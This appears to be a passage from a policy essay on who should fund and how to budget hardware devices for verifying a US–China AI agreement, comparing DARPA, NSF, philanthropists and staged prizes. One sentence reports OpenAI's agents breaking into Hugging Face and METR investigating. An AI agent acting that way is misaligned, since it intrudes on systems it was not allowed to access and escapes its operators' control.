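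Choosing which claims to verify would cost little and help developers immediately. Amodo asks companies and governments to say which claims matter most, because some tools can check several and others only one. Cankaya describes taps with reruns as a platform with many uses, including distinguishing training from inference and confirming that a data center runs only approved models. If governments cared only about the total amount of computing, power sensors might be a better purchase.

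Philanthropists could set up AIVEC without a government, using what IFP calls the "general manager" model, which roughly means making one person responsible for solving the whole problem. IFP still expects government involvement to be crucial, because rival AI companies may not work closely together without it, governments know best what an agreement would have to check, and their early participation would build confidence in the technology. These are good reasons to involve a government before building a pilot data center, but they matter much less for a bench demonstration, which needs no AI company's permission.

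AIVEC would also need money from outside CAISI. IFP recommends that Congress give CAISI at least $84 million a year for all its work, and the pilot data center budgeted below would use most of one year's funds.

CAISI's parent agency, NIST, already runs an AI consortium, which began in 2023 with more than 280 organizations and is now seeking more members. It aims to improve AI evaluation, support science that uses AI, and promote American AI technology. The last aim would make the consortium a poor place to develop a device that China has to trust.

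### Government research programs

IFP proposes that DARPA pay for complete prototypes and that the NSF fund the underlying science through X-Labs or agreements with industry. Either agency could later give small-business grants to startups whose devices might sell.

DARPA already spends sums this large on testing hardware built by others. In July 2026 it signed a $125 million agreement with the quantum computing company PsiQuantum, largely to evaluate its machines (Bennet, 2026, *PsiQuantum, DARPA Sign $125M QBI Agreement*). The agreement is worth more than four times the cost of the FlexHEG program that Ammann and Dalrymple proposed.

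Project Vela, IFP's model for the DARPA program, tried several methods at once. Its satellites monitored space and the atmosphere for nuclear explosions, while its seismology branch paid for about 120 standard seismic stations in some 60 countries. Scientists everywhere could use the stations' records, which later helped confirm the theory of plate tectonics. The 1963 treaty banned nuclear tests in the air, in space and under water but allowed them underground, where the two sides could not agree on inspections. The ban therefore covered roughly the tests that each side could monitor from outside the other's territory.

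The United States could operate Vela satellites from orbit without the Soviet Union's trust or access to its territory. A network tap has to sit inside the other government's data center, so even if DARPA built one as well engineered as Vela, China could still refuse to install it.

*Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) suggests giving the job to one of the Energy Department's national laboratories. The laboratory would study new devices alongside older methods such as inspections, bring in Nvidia through a defense contract, and possibly work with foreign projects such as Britain's Safeguarded AI. Two of these laboratories, Los Alamos and Sandia, built the detectors for the Vela satellites. A defense contract would pay Nvidia to cooperate, which few donors could afford.

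### Prizes and gifts

A prize costs its funder little if nobody wins. Under a 2010 law, American agencies can accept private money for a prize competition and let a nonprofit run it, but they may not give donors special consideration in return. An AI company could therefore pay for a CAISI prize without buying favorable treatment. The drawback is that teams must get their own hardware before they can win anything.

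A staged competition pays teams as they work. The German innovation agency SPRIND and its Dutch counterpart NADI have started one to speed up chip design with AI (Hart, 2026, *SPRIND, NADI Launch €40M AI-Native Chip Design Challenge*). Over 20 months, seven teams get €2.6 million each, and then three finalists get €7 million each. The competition is unrelated to AI agreements, but a funder could copy its structure. Three competing demonstrations of the kind budgeted below would cost about $4 million, and the funder would then pay to turn only the best one into a chip.

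AI companies can donate the hardware that other funders have to buy. The racks for the pilot data center would be worth about $39 million, less than 2 percent of the value of the tools and credits that companies gave the Genesis Mission in October.

Gifts can make a test look less independent. After OpenAI's agents broke into the model-sharing site Hugging Face in July, the evaluation group METR investigated using $400,000 worth of AI tokens, which OpenAI paid for, according to *California is deciding who may verify AI* (Stan, 2026). A company that supplies tokens can stop supplying them, though the payment is not evidence that METR softened its findings. A rack given outright is safer, because the donor cannot take it back after an embarrassing result. Lucid Computing settled the rules for publishing its testbed's results before testing began, and a consortium could require its donors to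 agree to such rules in advance.

The table gives a rough judgment of what each payer could supply for a device that the United States and China would both have to accept.

| Payer | Money | AI hardware | Skilled attackers | Trust from China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIVEC | Depends on its members | Strong if companies donate | Could involve US intelligence agencies | Weak with a US agency in charge |
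| DARPA | Strong | Would have to buy it | Strong | Very weak |
| NSF | Strong | Would have to buy it | University laboratories | Moderate if teams publish everything |
| Energy Department laboratory | Strong | Has some already | Strong | Weak |
| AI companies | Strong, but often in credits | Strongest | Their own security teams | Weak, because the agreement would restrict them |
| Philanthropists | Enough for a prototype | Would have to buy or borrow it | Could hire private teams | Moderate if teams publish everything |

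IFP recommends running several programs in parallel, because AIVEC could draw on industry and DARPA on its knowledge of national security. It also recommends that the NSF save its limited funds if philanthropists fill the gap.

Some work is going ahead without these programs. Amodo and Lucid Computing are building their pilots. In July, the AI Futures Project's *Plan A* listed as a priority the capacity to retrofit data centers so that they can run only inference, and noted that parts of that work were already in progress.

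### A budget in three sizes

The budget below reuses the earlier estimates for chips, attacks and trials, and the same pay of $250,000 per person per year. The totals are cumulative.

| Item | Basis | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| **Demonstration from bought parts** | | |
| Engineers | Five people for four months | $0.42 million |
| FPGAs and optical parts | Ten FPGAs at $4,000 each, plus an assumed $10,000 | $0.05 million |
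| One AI server to monitor and one for reruns | Assumed $300,000 each | $0.60 million |
| First small attack, and repairs | Four people for three months | $0.25 million |
| **Running total** | | **$1.32 million** |
| **Tested prototype with one custom chip** | | |
| Attack on the FPGA version | Private attack on a tap | $1.00 million |
| Custom chip | Small guarantee processor at 65 nm | $6.65 million |
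| Enclosure and rule-checking software | Assumed 12 person-years | $3.00 million |
| Attack on the finished chip and enclosure | Same as the first attack | $1.00 million |
| Field trial | One year on a host's own rack | $3.17 million |
| **Running total** | | **$16.14 million** |
| **Pilot data center** | | |
| Ten racks for ordinary AI work | $3 million each | $30.00 million |
| Three racks for reruns | One each for two states and a third party | $9.00 million |
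| Taps, gateway, sensors and enclosures | Assumption | $2.00 million |
| Secure hall, power, cooling and guards | Assumption, for two years | $8.00 million |
| Staff | 20 people for two years | $10.00 million |
| Attacks | Four at $1 million each | $4.00 million |
| **Running total** | | **$79.14 million** |

The two AI servers make up 46 percent of the cost of the demonstration. A team that borrowed them would need only about $720,000.

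The custom chip is the largest item in the tested prototype, at 41 percent of its cost, and pay accounts for nearly 80 percent of the whole $16 million. The total could range from $13.7 million to $21.2 million, depending on how long the chip takes to design. The $3 million figure for the enclosure and software is the least certain. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* estimates $10 million to $100 million for a complete system, so that figure could be several times too low.

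The pilot's largest expense is AI hardware. The 13 racks cost $39 million, and the final running total would fall to about $40 million if companies lent them. The verification devices are a minor expense. Cankaya estimates that taps on a data center's internal traffic would add 0.2 to 1.5 percent to the building's total cost, which is less than $1 million here. The budget allows more because it also covers other devices and because small orders are expensive. Cankaya expects that operators would have to introduce these internal taps gradually and sample the traffic instead of capturing all of it.

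Equipping the world's data centers would cost far more than the research. Rodriguez and Cox, summarizing Plan A, put the cost of the initial hardware in the single-digit billions of dollars, or perhaps 0.1 to 1 percent of the cost of each new data center. Even if deployment cost only $1 billion, everything in the table would cost about 8 percent as much.

### Would a focused research organization have enough?

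A focused research organization would employ the engineers for a verification device in one place for a fixed term. Longview Philanthropy considered starting one in 2025 with $2 million to $10 million in seed money, and wanted working FlexHEGs within two to three years. It was looking for founders who had designed, manufactured or secured hardware in industry. Longview's entire call for proposals had the same budget range, so a seed grant at the top of that range could have left nothing for other projects. Longview has not said publicly whether it funded such an organization.

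A $2 million grant would pay for the demonstration and about two thirds of the first full attack. With $10 million, the organization could also make the chip and have it attacked, but it would have nothing left for an enclosure, software or a field trial. Even the larger grant would therefore probably not produce a working FlexHEG, though it would produce enough evidence to ask other donors for the remaining money.

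The three-year, $30 million program in Ammann and Dalrymple's IFP essay would cover the tested prototype and leave almost $14 million. A second team could design its own chip, enclosure and software for $9.65 million, bringing the total to $25.8 million.

The spare money matters because the essay leaves open how to organize the program. A DARPA-style program would fund competing teams and could test several ideas in parallel. An FRO would probably move faster because its engineers would work together every day. Competition looks more useful while the best design is uncertain, and an FRO would make more sense once a demonstration had settled the main choices.

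Ammann and Dalrymple want a prototype at technology readiness level 5 or 6 on the usual nine-level scale, meaning it works in realistic conditions but is not yet in ordinary use. Industry would then develop it further using open specifications. The money is enough for this, but the schedule is tight. Ten engineers would need all three years to finish the chip, leaving no time to attack it or try it in a data center. The program could meet its deadline by testing an FPGA version instead, or by hiring more engineers. Ten million dollars a year would pay 40 people, almost as many as IFP estimates work on technical verification worldwide.

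### Parts first or chips first?

The main argument for starting with bought parts is that most of them already exist. *If you can't trust then verify*, a simplified account of Cankaya's design, concludes that the remaining work is mostly combining existing technologies at a reasonable cost. It also points out that the design suits inference, where each answer follows from one request, but that a rerun of ordinary training might need the whole data center because all the chips exchange data constantly. A demonstration could examine this problem, and if engineers cannot solve it, they should find out before they design a chip around the same method.

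Others would start work on the chips now because they take the longest. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) warns that some verification research must begin early because it needs substantial serial time, which is time spent on steps that have to follow one another, such as testing a chip before correcting it. Extra money does little to shorten that time.

Which view is right depends partly on when governments will want an agreement. Suppose that funding arrives in January 2027.

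#### An agreement wanted within one year

Engineers could finish the demonstration by the end of April, and the attackers could finish by the end of October. That would leave two months to repair flaws and install devices at a few sites. A team that started a chip project on the same day would still be designing the first version of the chip.

The agreement would therefore depend mainly on inspectors, intelligence and audited reports like those Lifland proposes. A few taps could help auditors check the declared chips but could not reveal hidden ones.

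This would still be a useful start. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023) recommends building an incomplete system early, with the legal authority and precedents to close its gaps quickly when governments want to. Some of the first year's money should therefore pay lawyers and data center operators to agree on who may install a device, inspect it and switch it off. If a government spent the year's budget on a chip, it would end the year without a device or any experience of using one.

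#### An agreement wanted within five years

Custom chips become realistic over five years, and waiting has a downside. The table compares three ways to order the work, assuming four months for the demonstration, six for each full attack, 36 for the chip and 12 for the field trial.

| Order | Time needed | Compared with a 60-month deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Every step in turn | 64 months | Four months late |
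| Chip first, with no demonstration or early attack | 54 months | Six months to spare |
| Demonstration first, then chip design during the early attack | 58 months | Two months to spare |

The case for starting chips early is partly right, because a funder who waits for each result before paying for the next step would miss the deadline. But a team that skips the demonstration may discover a basic mistake only when its chips come back from the factory, and fixing it could easily use up the six months the team had saved.

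A better plan would be to run the field trial with FPGAs while the chip is still in design. Engineers could then fix the causes of false alarms before tapeout. The finished chip would need a shorter trial, perhaps six months, so the whole plan would take 52 months. The extra trial would add about $1 million to the cost.

Starting work on the chip alongside the demonstration would save another four months. Ten engineers would cost about $830,000 over that time, and the money might be wasted if the demonstration failed. A funder with $2 million cannot afford that risk, but one with $30 million should probably take it, provided that the engineers come from the chip industry and not from the 50 or so people already in the field.

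Even the 52-month plan would leave only eight months to manufacture and install the devices. Harack and colleagues' five-year estimate also includes a data center that both sides have verified, and the two governments would have to choose its site and inspect its construction. Talks about the site could start now at very little cost, as could talks with chipmakers about adding guarantee processors to future AI chips.

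Nobody knows which deadline is more realistic, but the work starts with the same demonstration and attack in both cases. If an agreement comes quickly, they are almost the only new hardware work that can be ready in time. If it takes five years, doing them first delays the chip by at most four months.

### Money that both states could trust

Whoever pays for a device usually chooses its engineers and suppliers and can influence which flaws they disclose. A rival government has to consider that the payer may have arranged a backdoor or kept a flaw secret.

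Shih and colleagues (November 2026) consider how to do research that both countries trust, and treat oversight, proofs and infrastructure as complementary. Joint work could begin with proofs, since either country can check published mathematics without trusting whoever paid for it. Infrastructure is harder to share because it involves equipment inside sensitive buildings.

Sheehan (2026), in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, favors "AI safety in parallel," in which each country does its own work without binding joint projects. This suits Cankaya's design, in which each side supplies its own processors. At American salaries, a second team to build China's half of the demonstration would add about $470,000 for engineers and parts. China has tightly restricted foreign nonprofits since 2017, so an American foundation could not easily pay for this team. The money would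 probably have to come from a Chinese university or ministry.

Third countries could pay for tests of the shared parts. IFP suggests that the international network of national AI institutes, whose ten members include Singapore and Kenya, work with China on verification. China might accept test results from Singapore more readily than results from DARPA, though the United States also belongs to the network.

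A joint test of the gateway's fiber splitters would be a modest addition to the two governments' dialogue on AI, since each country could take a random sample home to examine.
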